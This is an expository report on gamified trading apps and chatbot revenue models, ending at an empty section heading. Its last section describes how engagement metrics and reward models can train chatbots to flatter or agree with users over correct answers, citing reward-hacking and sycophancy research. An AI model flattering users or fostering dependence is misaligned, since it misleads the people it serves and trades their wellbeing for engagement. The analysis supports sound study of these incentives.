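In its 2022 experiment, the Ontario regulator randomly assigned 2,430 Canadians to three versions of a simulated trading app. Each person had $10,000 of play money to invest over seven simulated weeks in six invented stocks, whose prices followed those of real, small technology companies. Participants earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance, so they had some reason to trade carefully. One group used a plain app, another earned 100 points for every trade, and the third saw a list of three heavily traded stocks each week.

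The points were nearly worthless. Twelve trades earned 1,200 points, which were worth one cent. People who received points still made about 25 trades, compared with 18 in the plain group, and the extra trades earned them a little over half a cent.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* reports a 2024 follow-up with 3,509 people and much the same set-up. This time, one group saw a social feed with invented posts from other traders. A second group saw the trades of a "high performing" user, which they could copy by hand. A third saw a table of how many people had bought and sold each stock, and a fourth saw a leaderboard of weekly returns.

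In *Digital engagement practices*, an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) gave 9,140 people 50 pence in real money to invest, shown on screen as 10,000 "experimental pounds". After making their first investments, participants had five minutes in which they could keep trading, at a fee of 2% a trade, or earn a penny at a time by copying out short strings of letters and numbers. Prices moved unpredictably around a fixed rate of growth, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and spend the five minutes copying strings. People using the plain app still made an average of 13.6 trades.

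The table compares each feature with the plain app in the same experiment. "No clear change" means that any difference was not statistically significant.

| Feature | Experiment | Number of trades | What people traded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-worthless points | Ontario, 2022 | 39% more | No clear change |
| Top-traded list | Ontario, 2022 | No clear change | 14% more in the listed stocks |
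| Social feed | Ontario, 2024 | No clear change | 12% more in the promoted stocks |
| Copy trading | Ontario, 2024 | No clear change | 18% more in the promoted stocks |
| Table of buyers and sellers | Ontario, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Leaderboard | Ontario, 2024 | 14% fewer | Not the aim of this test |
| Push alerts | UK, 2024 | 11% more | Riskiest investments up from 36% to about 39% of trades |
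| Points and a prize draw | UK, 2024 | 12% more | Riskiest investments up from 36% to 38% of trades |
| Leaderboard | UK, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Flashing prices | UK, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |

The result on points is the most convincing, because two regulators using quite different designs both found that points increased trading. In the UK version, each purchase had a 70% chance of earning points toward a £10 prize draw. With so many participants, the draw was worth about a tenth of a penny to each of them. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the UK than in Ontario because the UK participants paid a fee to trade, which would mean that fees partly protect people from the effect of points.

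Lists, feeds and copying changed which stocks people traded without making them trade more. In the 2022 experiment, the listed stocks made up 50% of the value traded in the group that saw the list and 44% in the plain group. That analysis was exploratory, so the difference is more likely to be due to chance. But the regulator's 2024 experiment used a similar measure as its main outcome, and two of the three features it tested had the expected effect. Copying probably had the largest effect because it told people exactly what to buy and how much.

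Game features don't necessarily increase trading. The researchers expected the leaderboard to do so, and the results surprised them. In Ontario, people near the top and bottom traded less than those in the middle, who perhaps felt their final rank was still undecided. In the UK, the leaderboard left the number of trades about the same, but people bought 6% more shares.

The evidence against confetti, the best-known symbol of the problem, is fairly thin. None of the three experiments tested it by itself. Gathergood and colleagues describe two others that came closer. Broihanne found that confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on how much risk people took. Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican found that celebratory messages and badges together raised trading volume by 5.2%.

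### What play money can and cannot show

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a feature changed behaviour. The groups were alike except for the app they used, so differences in age, experience or taste for gambling can't easily explain the results.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of financial harm. In the 2022 Ontario experiment, all three groups ended with similar balances. This is unsurprising, because trades were free and seven simulated weeks left little time for losses from bad habits to build up. In the UK experiment, each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower. The prize draw led to 1.6 more trades, which at that rate would lower returns by about 0.16 percentage points. But individual returns varied so much, with a standard deviation of nearly 29 percentage points, that a sample of 9,140 people was too small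 to detect such a loss.

The clearest cost to people in the UK experiment was lost pay from the typing task. All four features drew them away from the task, and they completed between 8% and 25% fewer strings. At a penny a string, they lost between one and four pence. The sums are trivial, but they measure what people gave up to spend time in the app. Flashing prices and the leaderboard reduced typing without significantly increasing the number of trades, so a count of trades would not have shown the effect.

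People may also behave differently with their own savings. They might take fewer risks when a loss would hurt, or become more attached to a game they play every day for a year. A session of about ten minutes can't show whether points lose their appeal or become a habit, or whether a playful app persuades people to open an account. Opening one could be good for someone who would otherwise never invest, but bad for someone who would otherwise have left the money alone.

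In a study cited by Gathergood and colleagues, Moss used records from real Robinhood customers and found that alerts about price moves of 5% raised trading by 25% immediately after customers received them. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiment with play money, but the extra trades weren't necessarily bad.

### Following the crowd on Robinhood

Barber and colleagues studied what real customers bought, using data from Robintrack, a website that recorded roughly every hour how many Robinhood users held each stock. The records they used run from May 2018 to August 2020, when Robinhood stopped publishing the numbers.

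The app's effect was hard to separate from that of everything else that draws attention to a stock. One that has jumped 30% will appear on Robinhood's list of big movers, but also in the news and on Reddit.

The researchers used Robinhood's outages as one test of how its customers traded. On March 2, 2020, Robinhood's customers could not trade for almost the whole day, while other brokers' customers could. Small investors' share of trading fell by 0.7 percentage points across all stocks, but by 4.9 points in the 50 stocks that the researchers had rated most likely to attract attention, so Robinhood's customers had especially favored those stocks. That preference could still reflect the kind of people who chose Robinhood rather than any effect of the app.

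The design of Robinhood's "Top Movers" list provided better evidence. The list showed the 20 stocks with the largest price changes that day, with rises and falls mixed together. Most financial websites list the two separately and give the rises more prominence. Robinhood's users bought big losers as well as big winners, as would be expected if the list had influenced them, while other small investors mostly preferred the winners.

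The list also left out companies worth less than $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared stocks just above and just below that cutoff whose prices had moved by similar amounts. The stocks that qualified for the list gained more Robinhood holders. Investors probably had no other reason to care whether a company was worth $290 million or $310 million, so this is strong evidence that the list itself changed what people bought.

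The researchers then looked at what happened after Robinhood users rushed into a stock. Each day they picked out the 0.5% of stocks whose number of holders had grown fastest, for a total of 4,884 cases. Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks returned an average of 4.7% less than a standard benchmark would predict. The shortfall was larger after more extreme rushes, rising from 1.8% when the number of holders grew by at least 10% to 19.6% in the 45 cases where it grew by at least 750%.

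The 4.7% figure measures losses after a buying rush, whatever started it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Top Movers list. In 73% of the cases, small investors at other brokers were also buying the same stocks heavily. The losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, and Robinhood users as a whole did not perform reliably worse than the benchmark. The people most likely to lose were those who joined a rush into a small company, and the list helped draw some of them in.

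### The case in Massachusetts

In December 2020, William Galvin, the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth and the state's chief securities regulator, filed a complaint against Robinhood. He alleged that the company had treated trading like a game to lure young, inexperienced customers into risky trades (Raymond, 2024, *Robinhood settles Massachusetts gamification case for $7.5 million*). The features at issue included confetti, digital scratch tickets, free shares, push alerts and lists of popular stocks.

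Galvin relied partly on a state rule that requires brokers to act in their customers' best interest. Robinhood sued in 2021 to stop the proceedings. The state's highest court upheld the rule in August 2023, which allowed the case to go ahead, and Robinhood settled for $7.5 million the following January. It agreed to stop using celebratory imagery for Massachusetts accounts, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood agrees to pay $7.5M fine to settle with Massachusetts securities regulator*. Robinhood also stopped sending certain push alerts, including those that linked to its lists of top movers and popular stocks (Atwood, 2024).

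The settlement is weak evidence that the features did any harm. No court decided whether they had, and the agreement also covered a separate investigation into a 2021 data security incident, so the fine was not only for features such as confetti. Robinhood said that the order did not find that the features themselves had broken the rules or had a bad influence on customers, as InvestmentNews reported. That is a fair point, but a spokesperson's denial that any part of the app, "past or present", was gamified is hard to take seriously, because the app once handed out scratch tickets.

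### Does payment per order cause game features?

The experiments and the Robinhood records concern the apps' features rather than how the apps make money. No experimenter changed how the app made money, and Barber and colleagues studied the customers of a single broker. The SEC's case against Robinhood does concern funding. It showed that payment for order flow affected the prices customers got, but not that Robinhood added confetti because of those payments.

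If brokers added game features only because they benefit from extra orders, all the brokers that take the payments, and no others, should have these features.

Schwab and E-Trade don't fit the first half of that prediction. Both accepted payment for order flow, but neither was known for scratch tickets or confetti, and their customers traded far less than Robinhood's. So accepting the payments isn't enough to make a broker turn its app into a game. But the payments made up a much smaller share of Schwab's revenue than of Robinhood's, and a broker that earns most of its money in other ways has less reason to chase extra orders. Heavy dependence on the payments could still encourage game features.

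Game features are common in UK trading apps, although the regulator has in effect banned payment for order flow since 2012. This suggests that apps have other reasons to use them. In *Playing the market* (2025), Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues sorted several of the largest UK trading apps by number of engagement features and examined the records of 176,159 active investors. The median user of the apps with the most features (at least five) made seven times as many trades as the median user of the apps with the fewest, and spent 44 minutes a month in the app, compared with 12.

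Canada also restricts the payments. When the Ontario regulator's researchers examined 12 platforms in September 2021, a Canadian one had some of the most elaborate features. Users who referred a friend had to open a virtual present to find out what they had won. One of the American platforms used none of the nine techniques the researchers looked for. The researchers did not record how each platform made its money, so the survey can't settle whether that affects its use of game features. It does show that a platform's country and its rules are a poor guide to how much the app resembles a game.

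Payment for order flow is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for game features. But a broader version of the argument still holds, because brokers have other ways to earn money from each trade. UK apps earn from transaction fees as well as subscriptions and interest on customers' cash, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*. eToro, best known for letting users follow and copy one another, earns much of its revenue from the spread between its buying and selling prices. The money comes from its own users, but eToro has much the same incentive as Robinhood to encourage more trades, so banning payment for order flow would not remove that incentive.

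A better test of the broader argument would be a trading app that earned nothing from an extra trade. Many companies outside finance use game features to encourage activity they aren't paid for. Nike's running app has awarded points for exercise, although Nike earns nothing directly from an extra mile. It presumably hopes that people who enjoy the app will keep using it and buy more shoes. A broker could want the same loyalty even if all its customers paid a flat monthly fee.

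Funding may have more influence on which activity the game rewards. One American platform in the Ontario survey sold credit cards, loans and insurance alongside investments. It gave points for logging in and for spending on its credit card, but not for trading. None of the 12 platforms had a savings-goal tracker, though the researchers knew of financial apps without share trading that did. Both findings are what one would expect if companies reward whatever earns them money. However, 12 platforms are too few to establish a pattern, and trading apps may lack savings trackers for more ordinary reasons.

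Funding and features may also have a common cause. A company that wants to attract young, active traders might choose a playful design, risky products and revenue from each trade together. The UK records fit this explanation. Customers of the apps with the most features had worse returns, but almost all of the difference came from cryptocurrency and contracts for difference (bets on price movements, often made with borrowed money), which only those apps offered. Gathergood and colleagues therefore warn that their results don't prove the features caused the losses. The features may have led people to these products, or people may have put up with the features to get the products.

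Changes within a company over time are more informative than comparisons between companies, because fewer other things differ. Robinhood gave up many of the disputed features after the Massachusetts complaints but continued to take payment for order flow. Pressure from regulators and bad publicity can evidently remove a feature without any change in funding. A case in which the funding changed but regulators left the design alone would be better evidence of whether the payments cause game features. The European Union's ban on payment for order flow could provide one, since the last national exemptions were due to end on June 30, 2026. If brokers that lost the payments then made their apps plainer, while similar brokers that had never taken them did not, the case that the payments cause game features would be much stronger.

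The companies could also produce better evidence themselves. The FCA asked the UK firms for tests of how these features affected customers' trading and returns, but none had run any by the end of 2022.

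## What advertising, subscriptions and metered pricing reward in a chatbot

A chatbot company pays for the computing behind each answer, and most answers bring in no money directly, whereas brokers that take payment for order flow gain from nearly every extra trade. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its computing costs at an estimated $9 billion or more. Whether a chatbot company gains from more use therefore depends on how people pay and what they talk about.

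### Who pays for the main chatbots

ChatGPT started showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. They appear on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. At launch, free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October.

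On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced $1 billion in ad revenue. That figure was an annualized run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year rather than money already earned. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day. The rate may well fall in January. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. That now looks out of reach, since even four months at the $3 billion rate would bring in only $1 billion.

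Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, and the research firm Sacra estimates that more than half of its revenue comes from business customers. But most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In October 2025, about 35 million of its 800 million weekly users, or roughly 4%, reportedly subscribed to Plus or Pro.

Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which surveyed the companies' official documentation as of May, found that Google sold ads in its AI search results but found no documented ads in Google's Gemini app or xAI's chatbot, Grok. Adblock Plus (2026) found in its own tests that Microsoft puts an ad labeled "sponsored" at the end of some answers from its Copilot assistant. Anthropic runs Claude without ads and relies on paying customers.

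Ji and colleagues note that Meta uses what people do with its AI features to personalize the ads they see across its apps. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about hiking might later see an ad for boots on Instagram, so a chat can earn money even if no ad appears in it.

### How an ad reaches a conversation

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of someone on the free plan who asks ChatGPT to help them choose a mattress. The ad system uses the current topic and the person's general location and type of device. Depending on the country and the person's settings, it may also use their other activity in ChatGPT.

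ChatGPT's ad system runs separately from the system that writes the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to look for ads that might fit. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests ads. Advertisers never see the queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

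Advertisers then compete in what OpenAI's help page calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser sets the most it will pay for a click or for a thousand views. At equal bids, relevance weighting favors the ad that better fits the conversation. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up.

OpenAI doesn't give its exact formula on that page, but a common version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a mattress shop bids $3 a click with a score of 0.9, its total is 2.7. A general furniture store that bids $4 with a score of 0.5 totals 2. The mattress shop wins and pays about $2.22 a click, the lowest price at which its total still matches the furniture store's.

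The winning ad is labeled and appears below the answer. Adblock Plus noticed that the answer sometimes recommends a competitor of the sponsored brand, because the system matches the ad to the user's prompt and not to the answer. This is some evidence that the ad system is separate from the system that writes the answers, though a few tests can't show that advertising never affects the answers.

In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a particular outcome, such as a purchase, so OpenAI often earns nothing from a view that nobody acts on. OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from topics including health, mental health and politics, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT Go expands globally as OpenAI prepares to test ads*.

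### What one more message is worth

The marginal incentive depends on how the company charges. For a single extra message, the company's expected gain is:

- with advertising: (chance that an ad appears) × (expected revenue from that ad) − (computing cost)
- with a flat subscription: (increase in the chance of renewal) × (profit from a renewal) − (computing cost)
- with metered pricing: (price of the message) − (computing cost)

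These formulas leave out some longer-term benefits, such as winning new subscribers, but they are enough to compare two very different conversations.

In the first case, someone asks which mattress to buy for less than $800. Suppose the answer costs half a cent to compute, an ad appears half the time, 1% of people who see the ad click on it, and a click earns $2. Each ad shown then earns an average of 2 cents, or $20 per thousand views, which is within the $15 to $40 range that The Keyword reported in the spring. The expected ad revenue from the question is 1 cent.

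In the other conversation, someone who can't sleep exchanges 60 messages with the chatbot about the end of a relationship. No ads appear. Each answer costs more to compute than the last, because the model has to process more earlier conversation each time. Storing some of the work reduces this cost but doesn't remove it. If the cost rises steadily from half a cent for the first answer to 1.5 cents for the last, the whole conversation costs 60 cents.

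The table compares the mattress question with the last message of the late-night chat. It assumes that a monthly renewal is worth $10 after costs and that metered prices are twice the computing cost.

| Hypothetical extra message | Mattress question | Last late-night message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing cost | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Gain with advertising | 0.5 cents | −1.5 cents |
| Gain with a flat subscription, if renewal is unaffected | −0.5 cents | −1.5 cents |
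| Increase in the chance of renewal needed to break even | 0.05 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |
| Gain with metered pricing | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

Advertising and metered pricing create nearly opposite incentives. A company that depends on ads would prefer that a late-night user stop chatting, while one that charges by the message would prefer that they continue, even though the metered customer is the one who covers the cost of their own use.

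The mattress question could also lose money under slightly different assumptions. If only 0.4% of people clicked, it would bring in 0.4 cents and cost half a cent. Many ordinary requests, such as help with algebra homework, attract few advertisers.

### Advertising and long conversations

Ads don't always reward a chatbot company for keeping people talking, though critics often assume they do. In ChatGPT, a longer conversation earns more only if it creates further chances to show ads that people will act on. Ads reward a television channel more directly for keeping people watching, because it can show the same advert to everyone and an extra viewer costs it almost nothing.

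Some long conversations can bring in more ad revenue. A person who plans a kitchen renovation over 40 messages may see relevant ads for tiles, ovens and lighting, and the details they give along the way can make those ads more valuable. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that OpenAI's ad system uses a language model to interpret what someone wants over several turns. By the thirtieth message, the user may have revealed their budget, taste and deadline, which would be hard to infer from a three-word search query.

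A chat without ads can also earn a company money later. Where OpenAI uses a person's past activity to select ads, the chat might improve the choice of ads they see afterward. Meta has more opportunities to profit this way because it can use the information in several other apps. But one more message usually adds little to what a company already knows about a regular user, so this benefit is probably small in a very long chat.

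OpenAI is also trying to sell more of ChatGPT's unused ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers bid for space across many websites. If these companies bring in ads for less obviously commercial conversations, more messages will earn enough to cover their costs. OpenAI would then have less financial reason to avoid encouraging long chats, even if its stated policy stayed the same.

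Advertising currently gives a clearer reason to worry about commercial persuasion than about compulsive use. In the hypothetical example, persuading one homework user to ask about laptops would earn more than persuading a lonely user to send another 60 messages. A company could make conversations more commercial harmlessly, by helping people find things they already want to buy, or it could create interest in products they don't need.

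### Subscriptions and the user who comes back

A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends another message, but it still pays to answer it, so it would save money if subscribers used the service less. Gyms have a similar incentive, since a member who stays at home pays the same fee and leaves the machines available for others.

But a subscriber who never uses a chatbot will probably cancel, so a company must balance the cost of use against the chance of losing the customer. In the example, the 60-message chat covers its cost if it raises the chance of renewal by 6 percentage points, say from 80% to 86%. That is a large effect for one evening, and it is more plausible for someone who was about to cancel and found the conversation very comforting than for someone who has talked to the chatbot every night for a year and would renew anyway.

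A company that sells chatbot subscriptions gains most from making people attached enough to keep paying, and less from each message after that. It could do this with excellent answers, but a subscriber who feels dependent on the service may renew as reliably as one who finds it useful. The company could therefore also gain by making the chatbot flattering or hard to leave, as long as the extra renewals brought in more than the computing cost.

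Selling upgrades gives companies another reason to encourage use. Free plans usually limit how many messages people can send, and those who often reach the limit have a reason to subscribe. If an extra free message costs half a cent and a new subscriber is worth $100 over the time they stay, the message pays for itself if it raises the chance of subscribing by one in 20,000. The same applies to customers on a cheap plan who might upgrade. A company with message limits can therefore benefit when people want to use its chatbot more, even if it loses money on the use itself.

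Investors may also reward growth in the number of users. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later. That measure counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who asks 500, so it rewards a company for bringing users back or attracting new ones, but not for prolonging a conversation.

Conversations may also supply material for training later models, which gives even a company with no ads or paying customers a reason to want more use. The benefit of one more chat is hard to estimate, because a developer may learn more from one rare problem that the chatbot handled badly than from another hundred routine requests, such as those for birthday poems.

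Subscriptions change the incentive to maximize engagement but don't remove it. They may even give a company more reason than advertising does to encourage late-night chats with lonely users, since advertisers are unlikely to pay for those conversations but the users might. Metered pricing rewards length most directly, though customers can see the bill and have a reason to stop. Consumers rarely pay for chatbots this way, but developers who build products on OpenAI's models do. If such a developer charges its own customers a flat fee, long conversations increase its bill while OpenAI profits from them.

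### What an ad click is actually worth

Marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze used sales records from online shops to study whether ads in ChatGPT work. The average US visit from a paid ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*).

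The difference came mainly from how many visitors bought something. About 0.37% of visitors from ChatGPT ads made a purchase, compared with 1.17% from Google ads, according to idw's press release about the study, *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). Dividing revenue per visitor by these rates gives about $240 per purchase for ChatGPT and $210 for Google, so buyers seem to have spent similar amounts.

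The largest advertiser whose prices are publicly known paid $1.72 a click. At that price, shops got back 52 cents in revenue for each dollar they spent on ChatGPT ads, compared with $3.40 on Google. To match Google's return, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents. At that price, the question in the mattress example would bring in about 0.13 cents, and OpenAI would lose money on it even though it is plainly commercial.

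The comparison has limits. The $1.72 comes from a single account, and other advertisers may pay less. Revenue per visit also doesn't count sales to people who see an ad in ChatGPT and buy the product a week later without clicking. Of 102 advertisers, 82% made no sales from their ads, but many of them may have had too few visitors. At a purchase rate of 0.37%, an advertiser needs about 270 clicks to expect one sale.

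OpenAI's August announcement gives a more flattering example, an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. But OpenAI chose that example, so the average across shops is better evidence. Even so, ChatGPT's ad run rate rose from $1 billion to $3 billion in the three months after August. Advertisers may be getting benefits that the study missed, or spending money to learn about a new kind of advertising. If they are mostly spending to learn, prices will have to fall or the ads will have to improve.

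Kaiser and Schulze also studied the effect of ads on ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations, using data on 1,898 shops and nearly 10 billion visits from June 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI introduced ads in different countries on different dates, and the European Union had none until just after the study ended, so the researchers could compare countries before and after ads arrived, with the EU as a control. They compared visits from ChatGPT with unpaid visits from Google to the same shops, which helps to rule out changes that affected a whole shop or country.

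After ads arrived, ChatGPT sent shops 6% to 8% fewer visitors through unpaid recommendations, though those who came were as likely to buy as before. People may have trusted the recommendations less, which would give OpenAI a financial reason to be careful with ads. Or they may have clicked on the ads instead, so the drop alone doesn't show that ads made people like ChatGPT less.

The study's annual figures help in assessing the incentive to increase use. According to the study, OpenAI spends about $5 a year on computing for each free user and earns about $1 from ads. If each answer costs half a cent, $5 would pay for 1,000 answers a year, or about three a day. The average answer would then earn a tenth of a cent from ads and lose 0.4 cents overall. Even the $3 billion run rate is only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

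OpenAI therefore has no good reason today to increase all free use just to sell more ads. But its projections for 2030 imply about $40 in ad revenue per free user. If computing costs and the number of answers stayed the same, an average answer would earn 4 cents and cost half a cent. OpenAI would then profit from most additional messages, and advertising would reward longer conversations, much as critics fear. Computing costs discourage this only while ads earn much less than OpenAI hopes.

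### When an ad costs more than it earns

The simple calculation treats each message separately, but an ad shown today could affect whether someone subscribes next year. Zhang and colleagues model this choice. For each question, a company decides whether to show an ad or give an ad-free answer. It should show the ad when

(expected ad revenue now) > (future profit after an ad-free answer) − (future profit after an answer with an ad)

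The cost of computing the answer is left out because the company pays it whether or not it shows an ad. That cost affects whether the company wants the question at all, but not its decision about the ad.

Suppose an ad would bring in 1 cent and a new subscriber is worth $100. If the ad lowers the chance that the user eventually subscribes by more than one in 10,000, the company should leave it out. The company therefore has more reason to show ads when the question is commercially valuable or ads don't bother the user much, and less when the user looks likely to subscribe.

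In this model, the late-night chat is a good candidate for ad-free answers. It looks like a loss under advertising because it offers little ad revenue, but each answer the person finds useful brings them closer to subscribing. That could be good for a user who gets real help, but the company gains just as much if the user becomes attached for some other reason.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated companies with different policies over time. Showing many ads raised revenue at first but left fewer users and subscribers later. Switching to ad-free answers after a period of heavy advertising didn't bring back what the company had lost.

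These results depend strongly on the model's assumptions about ads. In the model, only ad-free answers add to the good experience that leads people to subscribe. If ChatGPT solves someone's tax problem and an ad for accounting software appears underneath, the solution doesn't make that person more likely to subscribe. People also become more likely to leave as they see more ads, and those who leave never return. These assumptions make heavy advertising likely to do badly in the long run.

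The model also includes an effect in the other direction, because seeing more ads makes people quicker to subscribe. A company could then use ads partly as an irritation that users pay to remove. In the main version, subscribers stay forever, so the company has no renewals to win by keeping them attached, and that incentive matters most for the late-night subscriber. The company chooses only whether to add an ad, so the model can't predict whether the company would make the answer itself more flattering or persuasive.

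### Who gains from a plan with ads

Ji and colleagues instead study how a company with no competitors designs a full set of plans. Each plan has a price, an amount of advertising and a level of quality, which can mean a better model, more computing for each answer or a larger message allowance. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell how much any given person values it, so it has to rely on people choosing the plan that suits them.

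This creates a problem for the company. If it makes the cheap plan better, some people on the expensive plan will want to switch, and it will have to lower the expensive plan's price to keep them. The model captures this with what economists call virtual value:

*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*)) / *f*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is how much a person values an extra unit of quality. *F*(*θ*) is the share of people who value it less, and *f*(*θ*) describes how many people have values close to *θ*. The term after the minus sign is the money the company loses from customers with higher *θ* when it improves service for this person.

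If values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the formula becomes *v* = 2*θ* − 1. A person who values a unit of quality at 40 cents then has a virtual value of minus 20 cents, and serving them would lose the company money even if computing were free. With subscriptions alone, the company would offer nothing useful to the half of possible customers whose value is below 50 cents.

Advertising can change this. If better service for the 40-cent person also brought in 30 cents from ads, the ad revenue would more than cover the 20-cent loss, and the company could profit by serving them as long as computing was cheap enough. This is how ads widen access in the model, and it is the best argument for an ad-funded free plan.

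People on the middle plans, which combine a subscription with some ads, are worse off than they would be without advertising. So are people on the expensive plan, even though they never see an ad. Suppose someone values the expensive plan at $30 and the middle plan at $14, and the middle plan costs $8. The middle plan would leave them $6 better off, so the company can charge at most $24 for the expensive one. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to $9 and its price falls to $5, it would leave them $4 better off, and the company can charge $26 for the same ad-free service.

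A limit on ads can help these customers by making the cheaper plans a better alternative, but it also reduces the revenue that pays for quality. A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the model, shows why a moderate limit can be best. Suppose a free plan gets 10 units of quality with the most ads possible, 5 with half as many, and none without ads. The maximum number of ads spoils 80% of the plan's quality in one case and 30% in the other. Half as many ads spoil half that percentage.

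| Limit on ads | Useful quality if ads are very harmful | Useful quality if ads are mildly harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 2 | 7 |
| Half the maximum | 3 | 4.25 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 |

Ji and colleagues found that a moderate limit can be best for users. This holds when ads spoil most of the service, but the same limit leaves users worse off when ads do less damage. A regulator therefore can't tell from this finding how strict the limit should be, or whether a particular chatbot needs one.

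The case against a ban also depends on what the company would offer without ads. In the model, the people who value the chatbot least would get nothing. But ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it had ads, and Claude still has a free version without them. One reason, which Ji and colleagues leave out, is that free users may later subscribe. A ban might therefore make free service slower or more limited without ending it, in which case poorer users would lose less than the model suggests.

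Competition would weaken the result for the expensive plan as well. A company can't raise that plan's price just by making its middle plan worse if customers can get a similar ad-free service elsewhere.

The model is of little help in understanding compulsive use, because it treats a larger message allowance as better service. The extra messages count as a benefit even if someone spends half the night talking to a chatbot and regrets it.

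Ji and colleagues find that as computing gets cheaper, the company improves its service and shows fewer ads on the partly ad-funded plans. Total ad revenue can still rise, because each remaining ad appears beside a better and more valuable service. But lower costs would also make long conversations cheaper to encourage. If computing costs fell by 90%, the 60-message chat would cost 6 cents instead of 60. A subscription company could then recover the cost with a 0.6-point increase in the chance of renewal, instead of the 6 points it needs now.

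## How business goals reach a model's behaviour

A company's financial interest in renewals, upgrades or ad clicks affects its chatbot's answers indirectly, through a series of ordinary product decisions. Each decision may look sensible to the people making it.

### From a company target to a trained model

A company first sets an overall target, such as revenue for the year. Revenue arrives too late to guide the people who adjust a chatbot from week to week, so they watch product metrics that they expect to rise and fall with it. In an essay on its business model, OpenAI reports record numbers of weekly and daily users and writes that "adoption drives revenue."

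Product metrics help determine which version of a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's routine at the time. Staff tried many small changes to training separately and combined the promising ones into a candidate model. The candidate went through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by in-house experts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their "usage patterns". OpenAI didn't define usage patterns, which are the closest of the three measures to engagement.

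A company can select for engagement without training for it. If it tries ten versions of a model and releases the one whose users come back most often, that version will tend to have whatever quality brings people back, whether that is accuracy or charm.

Users' reactions can also enter the training itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Some of the scores usually come from a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. The standard method assumes that

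chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 55% of the time. A reward model can fit that result by scoring the flattering answer 0.2 higher. That gap doesn't show why people chose as they did. If training pushes hard toward higher scores, the chatbot may end up flattering people nearly every time, even though they chose flattery only 55% of the time.

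Reward models learn to favor answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the model had already given its highest score to the correct answer. The researchers then added a suggestion from the user, which was sometimes wrong. All five showed a statistically significant bias toward agreeing with the user, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. A reward model can therefore identify the correct answer and still reward a chatbot for abandoning it to agree with the user. OpenAI's reward models are private, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

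More capable chatbots may exploit this weakness more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user already believes.

Part of the trouble is that a thumbs-up arrives seconds after an answer, whereas bad advice about a marriage may take months to do its damage. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot in a month and ends up feeling worse, the developer can't tell which conversation, if any, was responsible. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that it drives developers toward quick, plentiful signals. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained and judged on slower outcomes, such as less regret or progress toward a person's goals.

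Anderson and colleagues also blame retention targets and usage-based pricing. That is plausible, but a charity with no revenue would face the same measurement problem and would also be tempted to train on thumbs-up ratings.

Operators can also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions they give the model before the user's first message. This is much quicker because it requires no training. A product manager who wanted longer conversations could add an instruction to end each answer with a question, and the change would take effect the same day.

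### How a modest weight changes the winner

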